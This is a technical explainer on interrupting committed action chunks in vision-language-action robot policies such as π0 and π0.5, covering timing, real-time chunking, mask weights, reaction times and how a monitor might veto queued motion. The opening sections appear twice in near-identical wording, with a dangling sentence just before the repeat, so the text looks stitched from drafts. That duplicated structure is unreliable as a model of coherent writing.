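# Interrupting committed action chunks in vision-language-action robot policies

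## What a robot is committed to when it runs an action chunk

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" into movement commands for a robot. Nearly all current VLA policies predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of future commands, often covering about a second, computed from a single set of images. The robot carries out much of the chunk before any newer image affects its motion. If a person reaches into the robot's path then, the remaining commands are still those the policy computed for an empty workspace. Interrupting a chunk means stopping or replacing those commands from outside the policy. How much an interruption can achieve depends on how far the commands have travelled towards the motors.

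Two well-documented policies of this kind, π0 and its successor π0.5, come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", to a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert produces the movements. The policy takes two or three camera images, the joint angles and the instruction, and it outputs 50 actions, which is one second of motion at 50 commands per second.

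Four quantities describe the timing. The symbols follow Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*.

- The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in a chunk. For π0 and π0.5, H = 50.
- The execution horizon, s, is the number of actions that the robot runs from one chunk before the next chunk takes over. A common choice is about half of H, so s = 25.
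- The control period, Δt, is the time between two successive actions: 20 ms at 50 Hz.
- The inference delay, d, is the number of control periods that pass while the policy computes a new chunk. If the computation takes a time δ, then d = δ/Δt, rounded down.

It is safer to measure commitment in seconds than in actions. On arms that accept only 20 commands per second, π0 ran 16 actions per chunk instead of 25, but the commitment was longer (0.8 s instead of 0.5 s). Terms also vary between software packages. In the *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)* documentation for LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, the "execution_horizon" setting is the number of steps over which a new chunk must stay consistent with the old one, which is different from s.

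The delay d depends on both the model and the network. For π0.5, Black and colleagues measured 97 ms of model time plus 10 to 20 ms for a local network, and put d at about 6. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) lists totals of 108 ms for a stationary robot and 139 ms for a mobile one, including image resizing and other overheads. Each additional 20 ms adds one to d, so an extra 200 ms brings it to about 16. Delays of that size may become more common as inference moves to distant servers. Physical Intelligence now offers its newest models through a cloud service, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that some early users had trouble with network connectivity.

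### Why policies predict chunks

One reason for using chunks is that the model is too slow to call for every action. A 50 Hz robot needs a command every 20 ms, but π0 takes 73 ms to produce any output on a desktop graphics card. With one model call per action, the robot would get fewer than 14 commands per second. A chunk provides as many as 50 commands from a single call.

Chunks also produce better motion, and they did so before VLA policies adopted them. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced chunking to imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Such a policy makes small errors, which grow as they carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Predicting k actions per observation reduces this problem by cutting the number of decision points by a factor of k. It also helps with pauses.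 When a demonstrator holds still before pulling a drawer, the image doesn't show when a one-step policy should start pulling. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) showed theoretically that, under suitable stability conditions, running a chunk without feedback prevents errors from compounding exponentially.

It is less clear that chunking helps because the actions run as an unbroken sequence. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunked policies with "delayed" policies, which compute a fresh action at every step but from an image several steps old. On Libero-90, a simulated suite of 90 manipulation tasks, a one-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, a chunked policy in 89.2% and a delayed policy in 94.0%. On a harder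 task, hanging up a tool, the delayed policy succeeded in only 51.6% of attempts, against 75.2% for the chunked policy. Choosing the delay at random at each step, which mixes predictions from images of different ages, raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues propose that older images help because they come from moments when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations, and that a mixture of ages acts like an ensemble of several predictors.

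I read two things into this for interruption, both tentative.

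## What a robot is committed to when it runs an action chunk

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own joints and a written instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" into movement commands. Nearly all current VLA policies predict action chunks, which are sequences of future commands, often about a second's worth, computed from a single set of images. The robot carries out much of a chunk before any newer image affects its motion. If a person reaches into the robot's way during that time, the policy computed the remaining commands before the person was there. Interrupting a chunk means stopping or replacing those commands from outside the policy, and how much that can achieve depends on how far they have already travelled towards the motors.

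Two well-documented policies of this kind, π0 and its successor π0.5, come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built π0 by adding a network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", to a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert produces the movements. The policy takes two or three camera images, the joint angles and the instruction, and outputs 50 actions, which last one second at 50 commands per second.

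Four quantities describe the timing. The symbols are those of Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*.

- The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in a chunk. For π0 and π0.5, H = 50.
- The execution horizon, s, is the number of actions that the robot runs from one chunk before the next chunk takes over. A common choice is about half of H, so s = 25.
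- The control period, Δt, is the time between two successive actions: 20 ms at 50 Hz.
- The inference delay, d, is the number of control periods that pass while the policy computes a new chunk. If the computation takes a time δ, then d = δ/Δt, rounded down.

Commitment is safer to measure in seconds than in actions, because robots accept commands at different rates. On arms that accept only 20 commands per second, π0 ran 16 actions per chunk instead of 25, but the commitment was longer (0.8 s against 0.5 s). Terms also vary between software packages. In Hugging Face's *Real-Time Chunking (RTC)*, a guide to the open-source robotics library LeRobot, the setting named "execution_horizon" refers to the number of steps over which a new chunk must stay consistent with the old one, rather than to s.

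The delay d depends on the network as well as the model. For π0.5 with real-time chunking, which fits each new chunk to the one already running, Black and colleagues measured 97 ms of model time plus 10 to 20 ms for a local network, and put d at about 6. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) lists totals of 108 ms for a stationary robot and 139 ms for a mobile one, including image resizing and other overheads. Every further 20 ms adds one to d, so an extra 200 ms brings it to about 16. Such delays may become more common as inference moves to distant servers. Physical Intelligence now offers its newest models through a cloud service, and its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions that some early users had trouble with network connectivity.

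### Why policies predict chunks

One reason to use chunks is that the model can be too slow to call for every action. A 50 Hz robot needs a command every 20 ms, but π0 takes 73 ms to produce any output on a desktop graphics card. With one model call per action, the robot would get fewer than 14 commands per second. With chunks, one call supplies as many as 50 commands.

Chunks also produce better motion. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) argued for them in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy human demonstrations. Such a policy makes small errors that carry the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered, where the errors grow. Predicting k actions per observation cuts the number of decision points by a factor of k. Chunking also helps with pauses: when a demonstrator holds still before pulling a drawer, the image gives a one-step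 policy no cue for when to start pulling. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) later supported the point about errors with theory, showing that chunks run without feedback can avoid exponential error growth and that this depends on the stability of the controlled system.

It is less clear whether chunking helps because the robot executes the actions as an unbroken sequence. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunks with "delayed" policies, which compute a fresh action at every step but from an image several steps old. On Libero-90, a simulated suite of 90 manipulation tasks, a one-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, a chunked policy in 89.2% and a delayed policy in 94.0%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool,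 the delayed policy succeeded in only 51.6% of attempts, compared with 75.2% for the chunked policy. Choosing the delay at random at each step, which mixes predictions from images of different ages, raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. They argue that older images help because they come from moments when the robot had drifted less from the demonstrations, and that mixing images of different ages acts like an ensemble of several predictors.

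If that is right, cutting a chunk short need not ruin the task, since the policy's skill does not depend on finishing the sequence. But these policies do well partly because they use old images, so a policy can score very well and still respond late to something new in the scene. Standard simulated benchmarks would hardly show this delay because, as Black and colleagues point out, they are quasi-static, meaning that little moves unless the robot moves it.

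Committing to a long chunk is a problem when objects move. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, fine-tuned π0.5 with several prediction horizons and found that about one second worked best on both of their simulated benchmarks. With longer chunks, the robot kept carrying out its plan after the object had moved. Even at ordinary settings, the robot acts on fairly old images. With s = 25 and d = 6, the first action of a chunk is based on an image taken 120 ms earlier, and the last action starts 480 ms after the first, so the last action is based on an image that is 600 ms old.

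### One action's path from camera to motor

The twentieth action of a chunk begins as a camera image. There is nothing to cancel at this stage, but the image may never reach the model. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes a common arrangement with two programs: a policy server, which runs the model, and a robot client, which sends observations and executes actions. To avoid wasted computation, the server skips an observation if the robot's joints have barely moved since the last one it used. Hugging Face acknowledges that this test ignores changes in the surroundings. The server can therefore skip a frame that shows a hand that has just appeared beside a nearly motionless arm, unless the client has flagged the frame as mandatory.

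Next comes the model. π0 spends 14 ms encoding the images, 32 ms processing the whole observation and 27 ms generating the actions. The generation method is flow matching. The chunk starts as random noise, 50 rows of meaningless numbers, and the network repeatedly computes a direction in which to shift all of them so that they look more like a plausible movement for this observation. Each step applies

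A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

where A(τ) is the partly refined chunk, o is the observation, v is the direction that the network computes, and τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions). Ten steps complete the chunk. All 50 actions take shape together, so the first is no sooner ready than the last. The observation also stays fixed throughout: the model encodes it once and reuses the result in all ten steps, and a hand that appears just after the camera took the picture has no effect on the outcome. An outside program can still throw the result away, at no cost in motion, because the robot has not yet received any of it.

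The finished chunk goes into the action queue, a buffer in the robot client. Every 20 ms the control loop removes one action and sends it on. If the robot runs the chunk from its beginning, the twentieth action waits in the queue for 380 ms. During that time it is only numbers in memory, and any program with write access to the queue can delete or change it. Normally the client itself does this when a new chunk arrives, either replacing the overlapping actions or blending them with the new ones. A person can intervene too. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* documents a mode for collecting human corrections in which the space bar pauses the policy. This basic design doesn't check the queue against the scene, so a monitor, a program that watches for hazards, must be added.

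The action passes from the queue to the low-level controller. In *π0.5* (2025), the actions are target poses for the arms, gripper and torso, plus target velocities for the wheeled base. Simple proportional-derivative (PD) controllers track these targets. A PD controller pushes each joint towards its target with a force proportional to the remaining distance, and damps the motion in proportion to the speed. The π0.5 robots had no trajectory planner or collision detection between the policy and these controllers. Once the controller has the twentieth action, deleting it from the queue has no effect. A different target can replace it one control period later, or the robot's built-in protective stop can override it. In tests by Black and colleagues, one way of averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate so violently that they triggered this stop.

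At the last stage, the motor has turned the command into torque and the arm is gaining speed. It is too late to cancel the command, but the motor or a brake can still oppose the motion.

### Predicted actions, committed actions and momentum

People use "committed" loosely for three different amounts of motion, and a safety calculation that mixes them up will be wrong.

A chunk contains 50 predicted actions, but predicting an action does not commit the robot to running it. With s = 25, half or nearly half of the actions never run because the next chunk takes over first.

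Committed actions, in the strict sense, are those that will run unless something outside the policy stops them. On a robot that finishes its 25 actions before requesting more, every action still in the queue is committed. A robot that computes the next chunk while moving can have fewer committed actions, but never fewer than d, because about six more actions leave the queue between the moment the model starts on a new image and the moment the new chunk is ready. Black and colleagues describe these actions as guaranteed to execute, which is true of the policy's own schedule, but a monitor can still remove them as easily as any others.

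The robot is also committed to the motion that its momentum makes unavoidable, so emptying the queue does not immediately stop a moving arm. The arm is usually still catching up with its last target, and it then needs time and distance to slow to a stop. That time and distance depend on the arm's speed, its load and the torque available for braking. Chunk length does not affect them, and neither a faster model nor a better monitor will shorten them.

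### Pausing for the model, or moving while it computes

Synchronous execution runs the chosen part of a chunk, stops, takes a new image and waits for the model. Asynchronous execution starts the model while actions remain in the queue. The timeline below uses s = 25 and a delay of 120 ms (d = 6) for both, and measures time from when a chunk takes over.

| Time | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
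| −120 ms | Camera image; the arm is still | Camera image; the arm is running the previous chunk |
| 0 ms | The chunk starts at action 1, from rest | The chunk starts at action 7; the time for its first six has passed |
| 380 ms | The chunk continues | Next camera image; the model starts computing |
| 500 ms | The 25 actions end; the arm holds still; next camera image | The next chunk takes over with no pause |
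| 620 ms | The next chunk starts, from rest | The next chunk is six actions in |

The original π0 and π0.5 experiments ran synchronously. According to Physical Intelligence, this avoided switching in mid-motion between chunks with different plans, such as one passing above an obstacle and the other below it, which makes the arm lurch. However, synchronous execution is slower and adds pauses that the training data did not contain. In the company's tests, its throughput fell steadily as latency was injected, while real-time chunking lost no throughput with up to 200 ms added. The gap is wider when objects move. On a conveyor belt with s = 10, Li and colleagues got 20% success from synchronous policies and 60–75% from asynchronous ones, because the belt kept carrying the target away during each wait. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

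The pauses had some value for a person near the robot. On the timeline above, the synchronous arm is at rest for 120 of every 620 ms, about a fifth of the time, and each movement begins from a fresh image. Asynchronous execution removes these pauses, but the next image comes 120 ms sooner.

An arm can pause like this only because of position control. If no new target arrives, the PD controller keeps the old one, and the arm settles there and resists gravity. Under force control, the limb keeps accelerating if the controller repeats the last force, and falls or coasts if it sends zero. Black and colleagues used force control in their simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks so that the robot could not hold its position and would need actions to keep coming while the model computes. A legged robot in mid-stride has a similar problem even with position control, since it can topple with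 every joint locked. On mobile manipulators like those of π0.5, the arms follow positions but the wheels follow velocities, so a controller that repeated the last command would freeze the arms and leave the base rolling.

### A hand in the arm's path

Suppose a position-controlled, table-mounted arm is reaching for a cup. It runs a policy like π0.5 with H = 50, s = 25, Δt = 20 ms and d = 6. The arm switches to a new chunk, and 200 ms later a person reaching for the same cup puts a hand in its path.

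When the hand appears, the controller has already received ten actions. Fifteen more are queued, enough for another 300 ms of movement towards the cup, and the policy computed all of them from an image that is now 320 ms old. An asynchronous robot will take the model's next image 180 ms after the hand appears, a synchronous one after 300 ms, and both then need another 120 ms to turn that image into actions. A monitor with its own camera feed could delete the fifteen queued actions well before then, but the arm would still be moving towards its tenth target, with the hand in front of it.

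## How real-time chunking carries old actions into the new chunk

On a robot that uses real-time chunking (RTC), nine of the fifteen queued actions run before the camera takes its next image. The other six run while the model computes the new chunk. RTC also gives the model these six actions and the rest of the old chunk as a pattern for the new chunk to follow. The first chunk computed with the hand in view is therefore based partly on a chunk computed before the hand was visible.

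Black and colleagues designed RTC this way to keep the robot from lurching when it switches between chunks with different plans. These plans can conflict even when the scene has hardly changed, because each chunk starts from random noise. RTC adapts image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. In RTC, the known part is the stretch of the old chunk that the robot will run anyway, and the model fills in the actions after it.

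### The loop, step by step

RTC works on an existing flow-matching policy without retraining. It runs two threads in parallel, which share the current chunk. The control thread sends one action to the robot every Δt and stores the newest observation. The background thread repeats five steps, described here for H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, with each chunk's actions numbered from 0.

1. Wait until the robot has passed the first 25 actions of the current chunk.
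2. Discard those 25. The old actions 25 to 49 remain, and they cover the same moments as actions 0 to 24 of the new chunk.
3. Take the newest observation and forecast the delay d, using the largest of the last ten measured delays.
4. Generate the new chunk while the control thread keeps sending old actions. The first d actions of the new chunk are the frozen prefix. Their time will have passed before the chunk is ready, so RTC steers them to the old values. It also steers the later overlapping actions towards the old chunk, but less strongly.
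5. Swap to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, start at the action that is now due, and record the delay that actually occurred.

The first step depends only on a count of actions. A hand in the picture does not make the background thread start any earlier.

Taking the largest recent delay reduces the risk that the model takes longer than forecast. If it did, the robot would run old actions that the new chunk had not frozen, and the two might not join smoothly. But a forecast that is too long keeps the robot on the old plan longer than necessary. Suppose one slow network response pushes the measured delay from 6 to 16. The forecast then stays at 16 for the next ten chunks, or about five seconds. Each of those chunks has sixteen frozen actions but is ready after six, so the robot runs ten further actions, 200 ms of motion, that RTC has tied to the old plan. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), which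 describes a foundation model for robots, uses the average of the last ten inference times instead. The same slow response would raise that forecast only from 6 to 7, but an average will more often be too short.

### The guidance equation

At every flow-matching step, RTC adds a correction to the direction v that the network computes:

v′ = v + min(β, (1 − τ)/(τ · r²)) · (Y − Â)ᵀ · diag(W) · ∂Â/∂A

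where

 = A + (1 − τ) · v and r² = (1 − τ)² / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A and τ are, as before, the partly refined chunk and its progress from 0 to 1.
- Â is an estimate of the finished chunk, which RTC gets by following v in a straight line for the rest of the way.
- Y is what remains of the old chunk, shifted to line up with the new one and padded to the same length. Y − Â is therefore the gap between the old plan and the plan now taking shape. The ᵀ turns this list of gaps into a row so that the multiplication works.
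- W is the mask, a list with one weight per action. The term diag(W) multiplies each action's gap by its weight.
- ∂Â/∂A is a table of derivatives. It describes how the estimated finished chunk would change if the partly refined chunk changed, and so converts a gap in the former into a correction to the latter.
- r² sets how the strength of the correction varies with τ. It comes from pseudoinverse guidance, the inpainting method that RTC adapts.
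- β is an upper limit on that strength. Without it, the strength would be infinite at τ = 0.

Black and colleagues used five steps and a limit of β = 5. The multiplier on the gap is then 5, 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25, so the limit matters only at the first step. Higher limits made the chunks jerkier and could make them diverge, without improving success in simulation. Hugging Face recommends a limit of 10 for policies that take ten steps. This limit would also affect only the first step, since the largest later value is 9.1.

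Computing the derivatives requires a backward pass through the network at every step, which raised the model time for π0.5 from 76 to 97 ms, an increase of about one control period. The derivatives also link the actions to one another, because the network generates the whole chunk jointly. A gap at action 3 can therefore change action 30, even if action 30 has a weight of zero.

The correction has to act at every refinement step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, trained a policy that started with the correct prefix in place of noise but received no further guidance, and the prefix drifted from its correct values during refinement. Their method, Legato, trains the policy under repeated guidance, which has full weight on the prefix and falls gradually to zero after it. On five real tasks, Legato was about 10% better than RTC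 in both smoothness and completion time.

### How strongly each action follows the old chunk

The simplest mask would have a weight of 1 for the frozen prefix and 0 for everything else. Black and colleagues found this "hard" mask too weak when d is small, since a few frozen actions may not stop the new chunk from changing strategy straight after them. Their "soft" mask gives some weight to all H − s overlapping actions:

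- W(i) = 1 if i < d
- W(i) = c(i) · (e^c(i) − 1)/(e − 1) if d ≤ i < H − s
- W(i) = 0 if i ≥ H − s

Here i is the action's position in the new chunk, e is about 2.718, and c(i) = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1). Across the overlap, c falls linearly. The exponential makes the weight fall faster than c at first and more slowly later.

For H = 50, d = 6 and s = 25, the formula for c becomes (25 − i)/20.

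| Action in the new chunk | Time after the image | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 ms | – | 1 |
| 6 | 120 ms | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 200 ms | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 300 ms | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 400 ms | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 480 ms | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 25 to 49 | 500 to 980 ms | – | 0 |

A weight of 0.88 scales the correction to an action. The network's own direction v still acts on that action, so the weight does not mean that the action is 88% old.

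The robot will run actions 6 to 30 of this chunk. Of these, actions 6 to 24 have a weight above zero, but only actions 6 to 9 have a weight above one half, so the strong part of the pull lasts 80 ms.

### How well RTC works

Black and colleagues first tested RTC on 12 fast-moving tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator. They added random noise to the actions so that a policy had to keep correcting itself to succeed. Chunks had eight actions, the delay ranged from zero to four, and each data point came from 2,048 complete attempts. RTC handled longer delays better than the other methods. The next-best method, bidirectional decoding, takes much more computation than RTC because it generates many candidate chunks and selects one that fits the old chunk.

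The soft mask also did somewhat better than the hard one in these tests, mostly at short delays, but the advantage may be small. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same 12 tasks with s = 4 and measured success rates of 78.3% for the hard mask and 77.8% for the soft one. Plain switching, in which the robot jumps to each new chunk without guidance, reached 69.1%.

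The real-robot tests used π0.5 on six two-armed tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a pile of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The team ran 480 episodes totaling 28 hours, some with 100 or 200 ms of added delay. RTC had the highest throughput at every delay, and its lead was statistically significant at both added delays. Even with pauses subtracted, it finished tasks sooner than synchronous execution, so the robot made fewer mistakes as well as waiting less. The difference in final score was large for the candle, the only task that did not allow a second try.

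Temporal ensembling is the averaging method that set off the protective stop in these experiments. The robot keeps several overlapping chunks and runs the average of the actions they predict for the current moment. If two chunks pass an obstacle on opposite sides, the average can go straight into it. In Kinetix, temporal ensembling did badly even with no delay. On the real robots, Black and colleagues tried one version that averaged a few overlapping actions and another that ran the model as often as possible. Neither could run with 100 or 200 ms of added delay.

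Other groups have had less success with RTC and more with the alternatives. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran π0 at 15 actions per second on a single arm. On their hardest grasping task, RTC completed 75% of the stages on average, temporal ensembling 72% and plain switching 46%. On the two easier tasks, the three methods were within about five percentage points of each other. RTC became much worse when Wang and colleagues added 75 or 150 ms of delay to the 55 to 64 ms that its extra computation already took on their hardware.

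RTC's robustness to delay was also limited in simulations with longer chunks. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that RTC barely improved on plain switching in Kinetix when chunks had 30 actions and delays were long. Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Tuner*, tested π0.5 on simulated LIBERO tasks, in which little moves by itself. At delays of 5, 10 and 15 steps, RTC succeeded in 89.2%, 72.5% and 31.1% of attempts, slightly below plain switching each time. A likely cause is that the straight-line estimate Â becomes a poorer guide as the prefix takes up more of the chunk. The robustness that Black and colleagues measured holds for their robots, but a team with a different arm or a slower computer should measure it again.

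### Consequences for a veto

None of these experiments placed a person or a new obstacle in the robot's path partway through a chunk. The points below follow from the algorithm, and nobody has confirmed them in a test.

When the hand first appears in the camera image, the next six actions are in the frozen prefix, so they keep their values from the old chunk. Making the policy better at recognising hands will not change those 120 ms of motion, but a monitor still can.

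After the prefix, the soft mask pulls the new plan towards the old one, whether the old one was good or bad, because W depends only on positions and delays, not on the scene. If the new image shows that the arm should stop or retreat, the gap Y − Â becomes large, and the correction back towards the cup grows with it. The pull is strongest on the first actions that the robot will run from the new chunk, which matter most with a hand nearby. The network's output v may still outweigh the correction, because it is computed from an image with the hand in it, but that depends on how clearly the training data taught the policy to avoid hands.

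A third problem is that deleting actions from the queue after a veto does not necessarily delete them from the model's input. In Hugging Face's example code, the program reads the leftover actions from the queue and passes them to the policy as the old chunk. If a veto stops the motors but leaves that copy in place, the next chunk will again lean towards the vetoed movement, so the veto has to clear the copy too. The prefix would also be wrong, because RTC assumes that the arm will run those six actions, and a stopped arm will not be where the new chunk starts.

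There is some indirect evidence that this kind of pull can be too strong. Liu and colleagues trained policies with soft windows of different lengths after the prefix. At long delays, the success rate was 73.2% with no window, 48.6% with a window of two actions, and 12.4% with a window of five, while the motion became smoother as the window got longer. The success rate may have fallen partly because consecutive chunks shared only four actions in this test, so at delays of three or four the longer windows reached past the last old action.

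### Why continuity can also make a robot more responsive

The safety argument for RTC is that it lets the robot replan more often. When the joins between chunks aren't smooth, there is a reason to switch chunks rarely, which leaves the robot acting on old images for long stretches. In Kinetix, with the delay fixed at one step, RTC's success rate rose steadily as the execution horizon s fell. Bidirectional decoding was the only other method that improved in this way.

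Li and colleagues saw something similar on a real conveyor belt, where RTC did as well as FASTER, a method that delivers the first actions of a chunk sooner. They argue that a fresh action helps only if the robot can follow it, and that a jump where the chunks join outweighs the benefit of faster inference. The model in *RynnBrain 1.1* replans often, predicting 32 actions at a time but starting a new inference every five steps.

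Replanning more often also changes the mask. With s = 10 instead of 25, the overlap grows from 25 actions to 40. The robot then runs actions 6 to 15 of each chunk, and their weights range from 0.93 down to 0.43. With s = 25, the same ten actions have weights from 0.88 down to 0.19, so each new chunk follows the old one more closely when s = 10. However, the next chunk takes over after 200 ms instead of 500, and the old chunk guiding it is one the policy computed with the hand in view. The dangerous plan's direct influence is therefore stronger but ends sooner. Finding out which effect is larger would require a test with a real hazard.

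### Methods that preserve different actions

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, move the work from the running robot to training. For each training example, they take a chunk from a human demonstration and pick a random delay d. They leave the chunk's first d actions clean, add noise to the rest, and compute the loss only on the noisy actions. Each action has its own τ, which is 1 for the clean actions. The network learns to continue from any prefix it receives. On the robot, the program inserts the old chunk's first d actions as the prefix and needs no correction term or backward pass.

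In Kinetix, training-time RTC did better than the original at delays of two or more, by a margin that grew with the delay, and very slightly worse at delays of zero and one. The team then compared the two on real robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso using π0.6, a later policy from Physical Intelligence. Success and speed were similar, but training-time RTC reduced the total delay from 135 ms to 108 ms, which shortens the frozen prefix from about seven actions to five.

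Training-time RTC preserves the prefix exactly and applies no explicit pull towards the old plan after it. This is an improvement for a veto, but actions 6 to 24 are still not fully independent of that plan. In the demonstrations, the clean prefix and the actions after it always came from the same movement, so the network has mostly seen prefixes that continue smoothly. Qu and colleagues argue that this biases a policy towards continuing its previous motion even when the camera images warrant a change. Their real-robot results offer limited support. Training-time RTC gave smoother joins than plain switching in all eight test conditions. Its success rate was higher in four and lower in three, including an insertion task where it succeeded in 80% of attempts against 100% for plain switching. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and none of the tasks isolated the response to a sudden change.

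Agouzoul also found training-time RTC steadier than the original in Kinetix, including at delays longer than those in its training. The best method in that comparison was A2C2, which uses a small second network to adjust the pending action at every control step based on the latest observation. It kept success above 90% up to a delay of eight steps with 16-action chunks. A2C2 can change even the actions that RTC would freeze, but it is trained to finish the task, and its training does not cover hazards.

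Masked action chunking, the method of Wang and colleagues, also trains the policy with random delays and ignores errors in the first d actions. During generation, it resets those actions to their old values after every refinement step. The remaining overlapping actions, 6 to 24, start from their old values instead of from noise, and the network can then change them freely. An engineer has no weight to turn down the old plan's influence after a veto. In Kinetix, the full method succeeded in 77.9% of attempts at a delay of four, compared with 45.1% for plain switching.

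*DiscreteRTC* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of policy, which represents actions as discrete tokens. Generation starts with every token masked, and the network fills them in over several steps. Because the network has already learned to complete partly filled sequences, it needs no special training to continue an old chunk. The program copies in the tokens for the prefix, and the network fills in the rest. This needs about 0.7 times the computation of generating a chunk from scratch, whereas RTC needs about 1.7 times. On a real arm that had to block fast hockey shots, DiscreteRTC's success rate was 65% higher than RTC's and 30% higher than training-time RTC's. The policies also differed in how they represent actions, so the gain may not come from how they treat old actions.

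The full DiscreteRTC design can preserve more than the prefix. The network may stop once it has filled in the actions the robot needs next, and any later tokens it has already filled in carry over into the next chunk. The Kinetix tests used only the prefix. Wang and colleagues examined the carry-over and found that the network filled in tokens all along the chunk, which constrained the next chunk more. After a veto, carried-over tokens could be worse than a soft mask because each one keeps an old action in full.

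For H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, all four methods preserve actions 0 to 5 in the new chunk, because the robot will have run those before the new chunk is ready.

| Method | Actions 0 to 5 | Actions 6 to 24 | Actions 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTC | Strong pull to the old values | Pull that fades from 0.88 to nearly 0 | New |
| Training-time RTC | Exact old values | New, but learned as a continuation of the prefix | New |
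| Masked action chunking | Exact old values | Start from the old values, then free to change | New |
| DiscreteRTC | Exact old values | New with the prefix alone; some exact old values with carry-over | New |

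## How long the robot takes to respond, and how far it travels

Whichever method joins the chunks, the robot cannot respond to the hand until its camera has taken a new image and the policy has turned that image into actions. The wait depends partly on chance, because it is shorter if the hand appears just before the camera takes an image than if it appears just after. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the range of possible reaction times, measured from the hazard's appearance to the first robot command that takes it into account.

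### When a new chunk could respond

The range of response times depends on two durations. The inference time δ is the time from sending an image to receiving actions. The execution time E = s·Δt is the time the robot takes to run the s actions it uses from each chunk, at Δt per action.

An asynchronous robot takes an image for the model once every E. If the hand appears just before an image, the new actions arrive δ later. If it appears just after, the robot goes through the whole interval E before the next image and then needs another δ. A hand that is equally likely to appear at any moment makes every reaction time between these limits equally likely:

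asynchronous: from δ to δ + E, with a mean of δ + E/2

A synchronous robot takes images further apart, once every δ + E, which raises the upper limit:

synchronous: from δ to 2δ + E, with a mean of 1.5δ + E/2

For π0.5 with real-time chunking, 97 ms of model time and 20 ms of network time give δ = 117 ms. A controller that sends a command every 20 ms would start on the new chunk at 120 ms, but the formulas ignore this rounding. With H = 50 and d = 6, Black and colleagues allow s to range from d to H − d, or 6 to 44.

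| s | E | Asynchronous range | Mean | Synchronous range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 ms | 117–317 ms | 217 ms | 117–434 ms | 276 ms |
| 25 | 500 ms | 117–617 ms | 367 ms | 117–734 ms | 426 ms |
| 44 | 880 ms | 117–997 ms | 557 ms | 117–1,114 ms | 616 ms |

Each extra action the robot runs from a chunk adds 20 ms to the worst-case response time and 10 ms to the mean. The prediction horizon H does not appear in the formulas, so a robot that runs 10 actions of a 50-action chunk can respond as quickly as one that runs 10 of a 20-action chunk, provided inference takes equally long.

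The mean response time is a poor basis for a safety calculation. At s = 25, the asynchronous robot has a 23% chance of taking more than half a second to respond, and at s = 44 the chance is 56%.

Asynchronous execution shortens the mean reaction time by only half the inference time, or 59 ms here. The benefit to the person is smaller than this suggests, because the synchronous arm stands still while it waits for the model, while the asynchronous arm keeps moving. At s = 25, the synchronous arm moves for an average of 297 ms before it responds, and for at most 500 ms. The asynchronous arm moves for the full reaction time, which averages 367 ms and can reach 617 ms.

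Lu and colleagues describe their timing model as simplified. It treats the delay as constant, although processor scheduling, network jitter and competition for memory all make it vary. The even spread of reaction times also assumes that the hand appears at a time unrelated to the robot's cycle. People near a synchronous robot could easily break that assumption, because the arm pauses just after the camera takes an image, and someone who sees the pause as a chance to reach in will appear at nearly the worst moment.

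### Finishing the first action early

According to the formulas, the robot can respond sooner if it runs fewer actions from each chunk or if inference takes less time. FASTER mainly shortens inference. Ordinary flow matching finishes all the actions in a chunk at the last refinement step, although the robot needs only the first one to start moving. Lu and colleagues examined how π0.5 refines its chunks and found that roughly the first ten actions follow straighter paths from noise to their final values. A few steps are enough to estimate these actions well, probably because the robot's present position and the current image tightly limit what it does next.

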